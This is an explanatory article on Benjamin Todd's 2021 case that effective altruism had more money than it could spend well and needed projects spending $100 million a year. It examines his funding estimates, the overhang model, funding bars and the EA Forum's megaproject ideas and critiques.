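# Benjamin Todd's 2021 call for effective altruism megaprojects

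## How much money effective altruism had by mid-2021

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others the most with given resources. It took shape around 2011, partly in Oxford. Benjamin Todd recalled in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) that it began with people asking how to spend money to do the most good. That question led to GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the most cost-effective, and to "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. In August 2021, Todd argued that EA now had far more money than its organisations could use well, and that it needed "megaprojects" that could each spend about $100 million a year effectively. His argument relied on estimates he had published a month earlier.

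Todd cofounded 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good. He also helped to start effective altruism in Oxford, according to 80,000 Hours' *Author archive* page on him. He ran the charity for ten years before handing over to Howie Lempel and becoming president, a change that 80,000 Hours (2022) announced in May 2022.

Most of the money Todd counted came from two fortunes. One belongs to Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook and the software company Asana, and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy, the main EA grantmaker in 2021, began as a partnership between GiveWell and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, by which time the couple had given over $4 billion with its help, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). The other fortune belonged to Sam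 Bankman-Fried, a founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had told journalists he would give most of it away. FTX failed in November 2022.

### Committed funds

In 2021 it was not obvious that effective altruism was growing. *Why Hasn't Effective Altruism Grown Since 2015?*, an earlier post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, described public interest as about flat since 2015. Todd gave such measures little weight in *Is effective altruism growing?*, which he wrote for 80,000 Hours in July 2021. He thought the movement's future impact depended on how much money and how many committed people it had, and on the quality of its ideas, much as output in a growth model depends on capital, labour and productivity. He tried to estimate the first two.

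Todd defined committed funds as the present value of the money that donors intend to give to EA causes, whether or not they have given it yet. He left out donors who might join the movement later, and people like Bill Gates who fund similar things without belonging to it.

| Donors | $ billion | Todd's basis |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | 22.5 | 90% of Moskovitz's wealth, which Forbes put at $25 billion |
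| FTX team | 16.5 | Forbes's $16.2 billion for Bankman-Fried after a July 2021 funding round; other founders also meant to give |
| GiveWell's other donors | 3.3 | $100 million a year, discounted at 4% |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2.0 | Rough guess, perhaps much too low |
| Founders Pledge (entrepreneurs' pledges) | 0.8 | 25% of $3.1 billion pledged |
| Giving What We Can (pledges of income) | 0.5 | $2.3 billion pledged, assuming 80% drop out |
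| Other medium-sized donors | 0.5 | Guess |
| **Total** | **46.1** | |

The first two rows make up 85% of the total, so errors further down hardly matter. The $3.3 billion figure for a perpetual $100 million a year is too high at a 4% discount rate, which gives $2.5 billion; it roughly matches a 3% rate. In the comments under the Forum copy of *Is effective altruism growing?*, Todd reported a correction from David Goldberg of Founders Pledge that members had pledged $5.7 billion. This would raise that row from $0.8 billion to $1.4 billion, nearly offsetting the first correction.

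The large rows are more doubtful. Todd discounted Moskovitz's wealth by 10%, but for the FTX team he entered slightly more than Forbes's figure for Bankman-Fried's entire fortune, most of which was in a young private company. He knew that the founders could not sell a large part of their stake without crashing the price. The Moskovitz row may be too low. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* quotes a November 2022 remark by Moskovitz that one public wealth tracker missed about $3 billion already in foundations.

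Todd guessed that committed funds had stood at about $10 billion in 2015, which would mean they had grown 4.6-fold by mid-2021. He gave this as 37% a year over five years (36% is closer). But 2015 to mid-2021 is nearer six years, which gives about 29% a year. He thought most of the growth had come in the last year or two, as technology shares and cryptocurrencies boomed, which an annual average doesn't show.

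Todd called the figures "extremely rough". He said they were mostly off the top of his head, that he had not checked them with the donors, and that the total could easily be wrong by $10 billion. In a talk that October, 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, he widened the margin to "a factor of five, either side", which would put the total anywhere from about $9 billion to $230 billion.

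He also warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value if the market crashed or a competitor displaced it. By the figures in his table, such a fall would reduce the total by $13.2 billion, more than his stated margin of error, to $32.9 billion. He thought a crash in technology shares and cryptocurrencies fairly likely in the short term. One Forum commenter feared that readers would remember the headline total, forget the warning, and make choices that depended on money that might not arrive. Todd agreed that the issue deserved thought but worried more about people not being ambitious enough.

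Ugarte, in *Dissecting EA's Balance Sheet*, redid the table about a year later and got $43 billion, give or take $15 billion. This only weakly corroborates Todd's estimate, because Ugarte kept Todd's method and weights and updated only some of the values.

### Spending and people

The movement spent about $420 million a year, of which about 60% came from Open Philanthropy, 20% from GiveWell's other donors and 20% from everyone else. Todd called this "just over 1%" of committed capital, but $420 million is 0.9% of the $46.1 billion his figures give.

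The mismatch of dates behind the slip matters more than the slip itself. Todd took a spending estimate he had made in early 2020, based on Open Philanthropy's average grants for 2017 to 2019, and divided it by wealth at July 2021 prices. In early 2020 he had believed that longtermist donors (those who fund work meant mainly to improve the long-run future, such as reducing risks from AI and engineered pandemics) were giving more like 3% of their capital each year. Much of the apparent drop to 1% therefore came from rising asset prices. Spending itself had grown by about 21% a year, from perhaps $160 million in 2015. Open Philanthropy's spending had reached $200 million to $300 million a year by 2017, and it deliberately stayed at that level for several years to evaluate its progress and build up staff.

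The 0.9% rate was below the median recommendation at a 2020 meeting of EA leaders, which was to give 3% of the movement's capital a year, or about $1.4 billion on Todd's total. A commenter who expected transformative AI by around 2030 thought even 3% was much too cautious and suggested 10% or more, because money left over afterwards would do little good. Another cited Founders Pledge research to argue that the best rate might be zero for now, since better opportunities could turn up later. Todd thought the low rate was a reason to tilt towards giving sooner, but a fairly weak one, because so much depends on the quality of the available grants.

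Todd estimated that the movement had about 7,400 active members, meaning people who would rate their engagement at 3 or more out of 5 in its annual survey. About 2,600 of them would answer 4 or 5. Todd at first mistook 7,400 for the size of this more committed group, and corrected the mistake in the comments. He estimated that the number of active members grew by 14% in 2020, with a reasonable chance that it didn't grow at all.

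### The overhang, step by step

Money had grown faster than people, and Todd called the result a funding overhang, meaning money committed to a cause beyond what its current people and projects can spend well. In *What I mean by "funding overhang"*, Cotton-Barratt (2022) describes a flow of people willing to do projects and a flow of money available to fund them, with an overhang when the two are out of balance. Todd had foreseen the imbalance in 2015, when he wrote that Elon Musk had just given $10 million for AI safety research and that Open Philanthropy had added $1 million because it judged that amount was enough to cover the remaining high-quality proposals.

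To show how the gap had widened he used what he called "semi-made-up numbers". He took the income that the committed funds could yield for ever and subtracted the cost of employing the members who would work on EA money:

overhang = (withdrawal rate × funds) − (members × share employed × cost per person)

Todd assumed that donors could withdraw 2% of their funds a year without shrinking them in real terms, and that they would employ 30% of effective altruism's members at $100,000 a year each. For 2015, 2% of $10 billion is $200 million. Employing 750 of the 2,500 members would cost $75 million, leaving an overhang of $125 million a year. For 2021, he rounded the funds up to $50 billion, 2% of which is $1 billion, and the membership to 7,500. Employing 2,250 of them would cost $225 million, leaving an overhang of $775 million a year, about six times the 2015 figure.

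Changing one assumption at a time gives the following, in millions of dollars a year.

| 2021 case | Income | Salaries | Overhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd's assumptions | 1,000 | 225 | 775 |
| Withdrawal rate of 3% | 1,500 | 225 | 1,275 |
| Withdrawal rate of 4% | 2,000 | 225 | 1,775 |
| Cost of $200,000 per person | 1,000 | 450 | 550 |
| Every member employed | 1,000 | 750 | 250 |
| FTX team's funds fall by 80% | 736 | 225 | 511 |

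Todd himself raised the possibility of higher withdrawal rates, noting that a typical career lasts about 30 years and that donors willing to use up the capital over that time could withdraw 3% to 4% a year. The size of the overhang is clearly uncertain, but in this model, with the other assumptions fixed, it would disappear only if funds fell to about $11 billion or the cost of an employee rose to about $444,000.

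The most important assumption in the calculation, which Todd did not list, is that members' salaries are the only use for the money. In reality the movement was already spending $420 million a year, nearly double the model's payroll, and much of that went to things like malaria prevention. Subtracting actual spending from the same income leaves $580 million. That surplus would not be wasted, because donors can invest it for later or hire people outside the movement, such as academics, as Todd noted. He was concerned about losing especially good opportunities that only people who share the EA outlook would take.

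Todd also compared the committed funds with the value of members' labour. At $50,000 to $500,000 a year for 20 more years, each member's labour is worth $1 million to $10 million, so the labour of all 7,400 members is worth $7.4 billion to $74 billion. His central figure was about $20 billion, well below the committed funds, whereas he thought human capital was worth more than physical capital in most economies. But the top of the range exceeds the committed funds, so the calculation is only weak evidence that the community had more capital than labour.

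### Which causes had too much money

Todd said the overhang was in longtermist causes and in "meta" work, which builds up the movement's own people, money or knowledge. Global health was different because it had charities ready to expand. A Forum commenter asked him how a lack of ways to spend money could be the bottleneck when bed nets, deworming and cash transfers could all absorb more. Todd accepted that global poverty was the most funding-constrained of the EA causes.

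His fuller answer depended on how much good per dollar a donor demands. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy would happily put a lot of money into a new programme more cost-effective than the charities GiveWell then recommended, so he saw a big overhang at that level. Around the level of GiveWell's top charities, he called the position "fairly balanced". A donor willing to accept 10 to 20 times less good per dollar could give billions to GiveDirectly, which hands cash to very poor people. Todd later wrote, in *Let's stop saying funding overhang* (July 2022), that the word "overhang" suggests there is a correct amount of funding. He preferred to talk about the funding bar moving up or down, meaning the expected good per dollar that a project must reach before a funder will support it.

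Longtermist donors had no equivalent of GiveDirectly to fall back on. Todd noted that money took longer to spend in AI safety than in biosecurity, because biosecurity already had a conventional research community to hire from and AI safety did not. The spending figures fit this account. Todd estimated in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) that global health received 44% of the money in 2019, AI 10% and meta work 6%. He described global health as already in "deployment" mode while the other causes were still building capacity.

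Not all of the $46.1 billion was available to the causes with the funding overhang. When a commenter complained that longtermists often treated Open Philanthropy's billions as their own, Todd replied that Alexander Berger, a senior figure there, expected a roughly even split between longtermism and global health and wellbeing. That would leave about $11.25 billion of Open Philanthropy's $22.5 billion for longtermist work. Bankman-Fried's stated focus on safeguarding the future suggests that much of the FTX team's $16.5 billion would also have gone to longtermist work. If all of it had, FTX would have supplied about 60% of the two big donors' longtermist money, and an 80% fall in FTX's value would have cut that total nearly in half.

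### What was scarce

Several commenters asked why effective altruism organizations didn't pay more if money was plentiful and people were scarce. Todd doubted that this would attract many people, guessing that doubling salaries would enlarge the pool of talent by perhaps 10%. For example, ten staff who cost $100,000 each and produce $1 million of value each yield a net gain of $9 million. Doubling everyone's pay to attract an eleventh would reduce that gain to $8.8 million. His critics thought he underrated how much money motivates people, including EA members. Todd calculated that if a 20% raise were enough to attract the eleventh person, the net gain would instead rise to about $9.7 million. Neither side had data on how applicants respond to pay, and Todd concluded only that higher salaries were "not an obvious win". He also feared that the movement's reputation would suffer if charities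 paid as much as banks.

In any case the people he most wanted were of a particular kind. He inferred three shortages:

- ideas, meaning researchers who could think of big projects, new causes or other ways to spend on a large scale;
- management, meaning people able to run those projects and hire many others;
- vetting, meaning grantmakers able to judge which projects deserve money.

Todd considered someone well suited to one of these roles as valuable as a donor giving at least $3 million a year, and often more than $10 million. For supporting roles, such as research assistants and operations staff, his range was $400,000 to $4 million. Yet such jobs were hard to get. Todd counted about 40 advertised over two months, or about 240 a year, for perhaps 1,000 early-career members who wanted one. He blamed the shortage of leaders, since leaders are needed to create jobs for others.

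Todd thought effective altruism lacked the kind of leader who could found another Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group in Washington and one of Open Philanthropy's largest grantees. He was already using the word "megaprojects" in the Forum comments, where he said he was especially keen to find people who could run projects spending over $100 million a year, rather than more non-profits in the $1 million to $10 million range.

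## What Todd argued, and by what criteria

On 5 August 2021, Todd turned his July remark about megaprojects into a public argument in the Twitter thread *Effective altruism needs more 'megaprojects'*. Infrastructure researchers use "megaproject" for anything costing $1 billion or more, and Todd's lower figure of $100 million a year confused some readers.

### The thread of 5 August

Todd wrote that most projects in the community "are designed to use up to ~$10m per year ...". He argued that, because of the growing funding overhang, the community needed projects that could use ten times as much. In a talk that October, he counted his own charity among the smaller projects. Its programmes were the same as before the money arrived, and it would have struggled to spend more than $10 million a year well.

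As evidence, Todd pointed out that the biggest projects from before 2015 were still among the biggest. Kirsten Horton's *Most research/advocacy charities are not scalable* (2021) quotes his list: Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (which works on AI safety) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Todd found this striking because the extra resources "should make new types of project possible".

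The list is weaker evidence than it looks, and supports only the narrower claim that no new kind of organisation had overtaken the old ones. By Todd's own account, most of the new wealth had appeared in the previous year or two, so founders had had little time to respond. Open Philanthropy had also deliberately kept its grants level since 2017, so the money available to founders had grown much more slowly than the wealth on paper. The older organisations had also grown. In July, 80,000 Hours estimated that staff numbers at the most central ones were growing by about 20% a year, enough to have doubled since 2015. Open Philanthropy already gave away more than $200 million a year, though by funding other people's projects.

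Todd saw plenty of funding, a fair number of interested junior employees and some ideas for megaprojects. "The biggest bottleneck seems like leadership," he wrote, with "more and better ideas" second. In July he had listed shortages of ideas, management and vetting without ranking them.

He called for more entrepreneurs, but warned that the work was hard and needed different skills from those used in Silicon Valley. In the July comments, he had explained that start-up founders often test many things quickly, whereas many EA projects depend on very good judgement. A commenter who had cofounded several companies added that anyone starting an organisation in AI safety or biosecurity would need the trust of senior members. The commenter said that earning it could mean starting in a junior research job, and that few successful founders wanted to give up status for several years. Another commenter,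 who warned that they might be misremembering, said that an incubator for longtermist projects had closed partly because its organisers thought there were too few potential founders to mentor.

Even the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose founder was Todd's model of a leader, was closer to the old scale than the new one. A commenter under Horton's post pointed out that its grant from Open Philanthropy came to about $11 million a year. Todd accepted in July that finding people to run $100 million projects "might require building a bigger pipeline of smaller projects". He also thought that reaching twice as many people, some of whom would turn out to be founders, might be more pressing.

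Todd also expected large projects to train staff and make more people aware of effective altruism. The value of these side benefits is hard to estimate. Trained staff are very valuable to a movement short of managers, but wider awareness is good only if the project goes well, because a failure on this scale would also attract attention.

### Three megaprojects against ten medium-sized projects

Todd's central argument in the thread was that three megaprojects would do more good in total than ten medium-sized projects, even if the megaprojects were a third less cost-effective.

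Suppose a medium-sized project spends $10 million a year and does one unit of good per million dollars. Ten of them would together spend $100 million and do 100 units of good. Three megaprojects that together spend $300 million and do two-thirds of a unit per million would do 200 units, twice as much.

Spending triples, however, and the extra $200 million buys an extra 100 units. That is half a unit per million, half the rate of the medium-sized projects. Todd did not claim this himself, and it is inferred from his numbers, but his conclusion depends on it. The megaprojects are the better choice only if the extra $200 million would otherwise do less than half a unit of good per million. That is clearly true if the money would never have been put to good use, but not if it could have paid for twenty more medium-sized projects as good as the first ten, which would do 200 units of good instead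 of the extra 100.

But twenty more projects need twenty more founders, and Todd thought founders were scarcer than money. Each megaproject in the example does about 67 units of good, and each medium-sized project does 10. So if leaders are the only real constraint, people able to run a megaproject would have to be nearly seven times as hard to find before megaprojects lost their advantage. That is a large margin, but it isn't obviously enough, since Todd's complaint was that such people were very rare.

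### Cost-effectiveness times scale

Todd stated the rule behind the comparison in a comment on Horton's post, which argued that charities made up mostly of desk staff would struggle to spend $100 million a year. He wrote that founders should optimise for "something like cost-effectiveness x scale", and when asked, he agreed that this was basically total impact. He said that, other things equal, people starting a new project should choose the one with the highest potential total impact, but that they often set out to found the most cost-effective one.

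He thought the habit came from looking at charity as a small donor does. The good done by a $1,000 gift is $1,000 multiplied by the good per dollar. Choosing a different charity changes only the second number, so the donor rightly looks for the most cost-effective charity. A founder has one career and can choose a project that will use $1 million a year or $100 million. The founder can therefore change both numbers, and a project that scores somewhat lower on one may score far higher on the other.

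The rule doesn't always favour the bigger project. Todd conceded that research and advocacy groups can often be ten times as cost-effective as big physical projects, so a $10 million research group might do as much good as a $100 million physical project. Even so, he thought EA members gave too little weight to scale, and that a shortage of leaders was a reason to prefer fewer, bigger projects.

A commenter then supplied the term that the rule leaves out, which is what the money could have done elsewhere:

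net good = (good per dollar − good per dollar of the next best use) × dollars spent

The commenter warned that this unrealistically assumes that cost-effectiveness stays constant as a project grows. If the next best use of the money is worth almost nothing, the formula reduces to Todd's rule, and a founder can pursue total impact without thinking much about cost. Todd agreed with the commenter and said his own rule was not a complete model.

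Applied to the three-against-ten comparison, the formula gives these results. The last two columns show units of net good.

| Next best use of money (units per $ million) | Ten medium-sized projects | Three megaprojects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.25 | 75 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 20 |

The formula also distinguishes between the research group and the physical project, which do equal good. The research group costs $90 million less, so it scores higher if that money could do any good elsewhere.

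*In current EA, scalability matters*, a later Forum post, recommends using cost-effectiveness mainly as a threshold, which means finding something at least as good as the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, and then looking for the version that can absorb the most money. In its example, a movement with $2 billion does about 17% more good by finding a second highly scalable project than by finding a second project that is more cost-effective but smaller. Another later post, *Why and how to be excited about megaprojects*, objects to how people had begun to use the word, because a megaproject is defined by the size of its inputs and nobody values the ability to absorb inputs for its own sake. Todd's definition formally meets this objection by including the word "cost-effectively", but the $100 million requirement is much easier to check than cost-effectiveness.

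All of this depends on knowing what the next best use of money is worth, and the commenters on Horton's post did not know. One thought that even in global health, where GiveDirectly's cash transfers set a clear minimum, it was uncertain whether a founder should bother with a scalable charity only twice as good as those transfers. Longtermist work had no agreed minimum, and the commenter thought people therefore either floundered or did the highest-quality work they could, without asking how much quality to trade for size. A reply proposed as the benchmark the last dollar that Open Philanthropy would spend on longtermist work, including investment returns up to then, but called its value extremely uncertain. It also offered carbon offsets as a lower bound, since donors could buy them on a huge scale and they probably reduced existential risk.

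### The October talk

Todd returned to the subject in October 2021 at a conference in London. In the talk, which 80,000 Hours published with a transcript, he said the movement was spending about $400 million a year and needed to reach more than $1 billion. He based this target mainly on Moskovitz and Tuna, who wanted to give away their fortune before they died and would have to spend around $1 billion a year fairly soon to do so.

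Todd saw two ways to increase spending from $400 million to $1 billion. The community could grow massively, or it could start projects able to spend far more than existing ones. The first would be slow, taking about seven years if spending grew only at the 14% he estimated for membership growth in 2020. The second would require six megaprojects, compared with sixty projects of the usual $10 million size.

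"I don't know what these projects should be," Todd told the audience. He mentioned three "very rough ideas":

- a worldwide screening programme to detect new pathogens;
- a school or university inspired by effective altruism;
- replacing the MacArthur Foundation, which was leaving the field, as the biggest funder of nuclear security.

Todd hoped that people at the conference would think of others. This fits his view that ideas were the second bottleneck. But he had no named megaproject whose cost-effectiveness he could compare with that of a medium-sized one, so the one-third discount in his August comparison was an assumption.

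Todd did hint at where to look. At a 2019 meeting, leaders in the movement thought 5% to 15% of its resources should go to "broad longtermism", which includes reducing conflict between great powers and improving how institutions make decisions. Todd estimated that the area received less than 1%, the largest proportional gap he could find. With total spending at $400 million a year, though, 5% to 15% is only $20 million to $60 million, so a single megaproject would exceed the whole allocation unless total spending rose as he hoped.

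He also cited Bankman-Fried as a reason for ambition. Perhaps 1,000 people had been highly engaged in effective altruism in 2015, and one of them had since become the world's richest person under 30, which Todd called "pretty good odds". A single success chosen after the event is very weak evidence about the odds, and FTX failed thirteen months later. In response to the collapse, 80,000 Hours published changes to its advice in May 2023, and it added a note about them to the transcript.

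### The funding bars

In the talk, Todd described the option of spending the plentiful money at once. For longtermists, the closest equivalent to GiveDirectly might be green energy research, which already received $35 billion a year and could take billions more with similar returns, or perhaps a billion-dollar expansion of existing pandemic prevention methods.

Funders were instead waiting for something better. In global health, Todd put their funding bar at around the level of the Against Malaria Foundation, which GiveWell estimated to be 15 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly. He found the longtermist bar harder to identify. Projects with a reasonable chance of doing something useful in AI safety or against catastrophic pandemics might get money, and funders hoped that these would be ten or more times as effective as green energy research. Because funders discount optimistic estimates,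 a new charity might have to aim ten times higher still and expect its estimates to fall.

These bars make it harder for megaprojects to win the August comparison. If the medium-sized projects only just cleared the bar, megaprojects a third less cost-effective would fall below it, and funders would reject them whatever their size. The megaprojects clear the bar only if the medium-sized projects are at least one and a half times as cost-effective as it requires. After counting what the money could achieve elsewhere, three megaprojects beat ten medium-sized projects only if the medium-sized ones are more than twice as cost-effective as the bar requires. Todd didn't do this calculation. His case still holds if funders had set their bar too high, or if the leaders freed by running fewer projects are valuable enough.

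Two readers persuaded Todd that a single bar could mislead. In a note added to the talk, he accepted that a start-up with a 10% chance of clearing the bar can deserve a grant, since the attempt shows how good it is. In a concession that supports the case for megaprojects, he also accepted that an organisation only slightly above the bar may deserve support if it could grow a great deal, because it creates more places to put money later.

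### Why Todd gave up the phrase "funding overhang"

The bars also explain why Todd came to regret the phrase "funding overhang", which he had used to open the August thread. It made people think that money was easy to get. He told the October audience that he had already caused similar confusion by calling the community "talent constrained", which made it sound easy to get a job. In fact, neither money nor jobs were easy to get. One commenter had said in August that EA founders behaved as if money were scarce because, in their experience, it was.

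By July 2022, when he wrote *Let's stop saying funding overhang*, Todd also objected to the concept of a funding overhang. He asks readers to imagine ranking every opportunity of the coming decades by cost-effectiveness and funding them from the top until the money runs out. The bar is the cost-effectiveness of the last grant. New donors or a rising stock market lower the bar because the money reaches further down the list, while discovering good new projects raises it. More money always does some good at the margin, so there is no correct amount of funding.

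Todd put rough numbers on the movement of the bar. The longtermist units are arbitrary.

| | About 2015 | 2021 | July 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health (multiples of cash transfers) | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Longtermist causes (his illustration) | 10 | 2 | 3 |

Todd's global health figure for 2021 is about half the 15 he had given in October, and he does not explain the difference. A factor of two is enough to reverse the comparison of three against ten. He thought a change of this size would affect few decisions in practice, but a factor of five or ten could affect many. By that standard, only the longtermist bar had changed enough between 2015 and 2021 to justify a new strategy, and his numbers for that bar were guesses.

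Vaidehi Agarwalla replied that the retraction fit a pattern in which 80,000 Hours promoted a simple idea to a wide audience, as it had with earning to give and talent gaps, and later published a post telling people they had taken it too far. Todd partly agreed. He thought earning to give had done the most damage, and doubted that anyone had chosen the wrong career because of "funding overhang". He said the main points of his 2021 post were still right because available funding had increased a lot.

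Owen Cotton-Barratt wanted to keep the phrase. He distinguished the value of spending more money now to get more work done now from the value of having the money at all. He thought the first was close to zero for some key longtermist work, but the second was well above zero because donors could use the money later. Todd's call for megaprojects is most persuasive, and also most risky, when both are true. A new project that can use $100 million looks very attractive when extra grants to existing projects achieve almost nothing, but it still has to do more good than the same $100 million would do in later years, and Todd had no estimate of that.

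## The Forum's project ideas and the dispute over scale

On 6 August 2021, the day after Todd's thread, Nathan Young asked on the EA Forum which $100 million projects might be worth considering, and received 56 answers. Some ideas would have expanded familiar work, such as eliminating diseases that vaccines can prevent. Others were stranger, including taking over America's private prisons and cloning the mathematician John von Neumann.

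Readers were unsure what counted as a megaproject. One asked whether a project had to cost $100 million a year or $100 million over its lifetime, and Young replied that it should eventually spend that much every year. Ozzie Gooen thought "megaproject" suggested something planned at full size from the start, so Young added a definition that Gooen had drafted. It covers any project that could eventually scale up to $100 million, including very small efforts that would first have to succeed several times over. In principle, almost any start-up could meet this definition if enough things went right.

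### Six answers and the $100 million threshold

The figures below come from the answers themselves and the replies to them.

| Idea | Spending | $100 million a year? |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers through GiveDirectly | $211 million transferred in 2020 | Yes, already |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory (pathogen surveillance) | $100 million for a pilot in 5 to 10 US states | Yes, at full size |
| Civilisational refuges | Over $1 billion, mostly for construction | Only during construction |
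| Center for Election Science (voting reform) | Over $50 million a year | Perhaps, with lobbying |
| Replacing the MacArthur Foundation in nuclear policy | Over $100 million since 2015, or about $20 million a year | No |
| Regular surveys of experts in every scientific field | $10 million a year | No |

GiveDirectly's total is less impressive than it looks, because $146 million went to people in the United States and the sub-Saharan Africa programme that GiveWell recommended distributed only $64 million. GiveDirectly was also the benchmark that funders hoped to beat, so giving it more money would have reduced the overhang but would not have met Todd's request for something better.

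The survey idea was too small to be a megaproject. Paying 50 experts in each of 20 fields $10,000 a year would cost $10 million a year, and the commenter who worked this out doubted that the project would need even that much. The Center for Election Science, which promotes approval voting (voters may support as many candidates as they like), said it already had a plan for spending more than $50 million a year, but this was its own estimate and it was seeking funding. A critic also doubted the value of approval voting, because in single-winner districts it would still not produce proportional representation or prevent gerrymandering.

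One commenter thought replacing MacArthur was the most "shovel-ready" idea, since a new funder could hire the foundation's staff and take over its list of grantees. But the field was too small for a megaproject. According to a later Forum post, *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, philanthropists gave nuclear security $50 million a year before MacArthur withdrew and $30 million afterwards. A new funder spending $100 million a year would have given twice as much as all of them combined gave before the withdrawal. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) expected the gap after 2023 to be only about $5 million a year, because new funders such as Longview had arrived. If the Forum post's figure of $30 million is right, the new funders replaced less than Toma expected.

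Commenters also disagreed about what MacArthur's departure meant, since it left an opening for others but was also some evidence that the grants had not been cost-effective. One person who read the foundation's evaluation thought the field usually achieved little but occasionally had a huge success, such as the arms control agreements of the Nixon years. Todd still included the idea in his October talk, although it was a fifth of the size he was asking for.

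Pathogen surveillance could use funding on the scale of a megaproject. The proposed Nucleic Acid Observatory would search wastewater for genetic material from pathogens, including unknown ones. In December 2021, Grimm, Hobbhahn and colleagues thought $100 million would cover one to three coastal states, fewer than the five to ten in the answer to Young. They estimated that covering every US port of entry would cost $700 million to set up and another $700 million a year.

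A much cheaper system might do part of the same job. In *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)*, published in January 2022, Snyder-Beattie and Alley proposed that a small team collect samples from volunteer travellers and sequence everything in them. They thought that even 100 random samples a day could, in some scenarios, reveal a new pathogen before it had infected too many people. They estimated that this would cost under $50 million a year, which is below Todd's threshold. If the cheaper system would catch most of what the large one would, it is the better project, but people searching for megaprojects would overlook it.

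Refuges have the opposite problem, because they need a great deal of money once. The person who proposed them initially guessed that $100 million a year might pay for very good ones, but later raised the estimate for even a minimal version to over $1 billion. Most of that would pay for digging and for bunkers with their own nuclear power plants. Each refuge would hold more than 100 people, supplies for over 30 years and more than 5,000 frozen embryos. Running it would cost far less than $100 million a year.

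Snyder-Beattie and Alley had the simpler aim of keeping some people in quarantine at all times by rotating them through a sealed shelter. They argued that this would protect humanity from a pandemic almost as well as a settlement on Mars, and much more cheaply. Snyder-Beattie roughly estimated that each bunker would cost $100 million to $300 million, based on what he called a shallow investigation without expertise in logistics. At that price a funder would have to start a new bunker every one to three years to keep spending at Todd's rate.

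### Can desk work use $100 million a year?

Many of the answers were for research institutes, forecasting organisations or universities. On 7 August, in *Most research/advocacy charities are not scalable*, Kirsten Horton explained why such groups seldom grow so large. Apart from the grants it passed on, GiveWell spent about $6 million in 2020, roughly half of it on salaries. If an organisation spent $100 million in the same proportions, and each employee cost $200,000 including benefits and taxes, it would need

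$50 million ÷ $200,000 = 250 employees.

That was a lot of staff for effective altruism, though not for a company. Todd had counted about 240 advertised jobs a year across the movement, so one such organisation would need roughly a year's worth of the movement's hires.

Horton contrasted GiveWell with the Against Malaria Foundation, which spent $65 million delivering bednets in 2020. She thought the movement should look for more charities that deliver physical things, and suggested vaccines for neglected diseases, low-carbon cement and gene-edited mosquitoes. But she counted eight charities that did only research or advocacy among the 13 that the incubator Charity Entrepreneurship had helped start. Leaders of large delivery charities would need to know how to negotiate contracts and manage supply chains, and she advised people to learn this in industry, government or big charities. Even the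 Against Malaria Foundation's spending fell a third short of Todd's threshold.

Haydn Belfield agreed with most of this but wanted to replace "physical product" with "product or service", because digital services such as GiveDirectly and Google also spend on a large scale. Someone else pointed out that GiveWell could use another $100 million tomorrow by granting it to GiveDirectly. Horton had left grants out to avoid counting the same $100 million at both organisations.

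Other commenters found desk-based organisations far above the threshold. Nineteen American universities each spent over $1 billion a year on research, and the research institute RTI had a budget of nearly $1 billion. The Gates Foundation spent about $240 million on management and general expenses while paying out about $5 billion through its programmes. Horton accepted RTI and the Gates Foundation as good counterexamples, and said she had not expected a research organisation to hire so many people. Grimm and colleagues noted that two think tanks, the Brookings Institution and RAND, spent over $90 million and about $340 million a year respectively.

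The Gates figures also show that effective altruism was far from needing a grantmaker of that size. Overheads of $240 million on $5 billion come to 4.8%. At that rate, overheads on the $420 million a year that Todd thought the whole movement was spending would be about $20 million.

A more serious difficulty is that EA organisations often want staff with a detailed understanding of EA thinking, which few people have. The Gates Foundation and universities can hire from a much larger pool. The commenter who had cited the universities replied that the shortage slows growth but doesn't prevent it. As a field matures, researchers break vague questions into well-defined ones that outsiders can answer, and GiveWell's work already looked far more routine than in its early days. The two commenters agreed that hiring speed did matter if the aim was megaprojects in the near term.

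The same commenter raised and rejected the worry that a research organisation of this size would fill up with pointless work, since large institutions evidently do make scientific progress. The commenter thought that Rethink Priorities, an EA research group, and Open Philanthropy could each pass $100 million a year without much loss of rigour, though this might take many years and might not be worth doing. So Horton's claim is wrong as a general rule about desk work, but it describes fairly well what EA organisations could manage in the few years after 2021.

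### The warning from infrastructure

Gooen's second objection to the word "megaproject" was that researchers find that dams, bridges and other very large projects go wrong unusually often and cost much more than planned. The Project Management Institute's *Megaprojects* cites an estimate that nine in ten such projects run over budget, frequently by more than 50% in real terms, and that many also deliver less than promised.

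An overrun of this size would matter a great deal to Todd's argument. A project that delivers everything it promised but goes 50% over budget is a third less cost-effective than planned, which is the full discount Todd had allowed megaprojects in August. If a megaproject was already expected to be a third less cost-effective than a medium-sized project, the overrun would make it 56% less cost-effective.

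One commenter doubted that the research applied, because it was mostly about construction and Todd had something different in mind. Another pointed out that Todd's projects would be smaller than the $1 billion ones in the research. That is a weak reason to dismiss the research, because $100 million a year forever, discounted at 8%, has a present value of $1.25 billion, as someone else calculated.

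Gooen thought the trouble arose because bridges, like many other projects, have several stakeholders and are hard to build in stages. He wrote that large software projects often fail in similar ways. The writer of another reply thought One Laptop per Child, an attempt to supply cheap computers to children in poor countries, was a more relevant case than bridges. This writer also thought many of the Forum's ideas were more exposed to these problems than bridges and dams, which are tangible and which engineers have long experience building. The person who had proposed refuges agreed that the warning applied to them, since much of their cost would be for an unfamiliar kind of construction.

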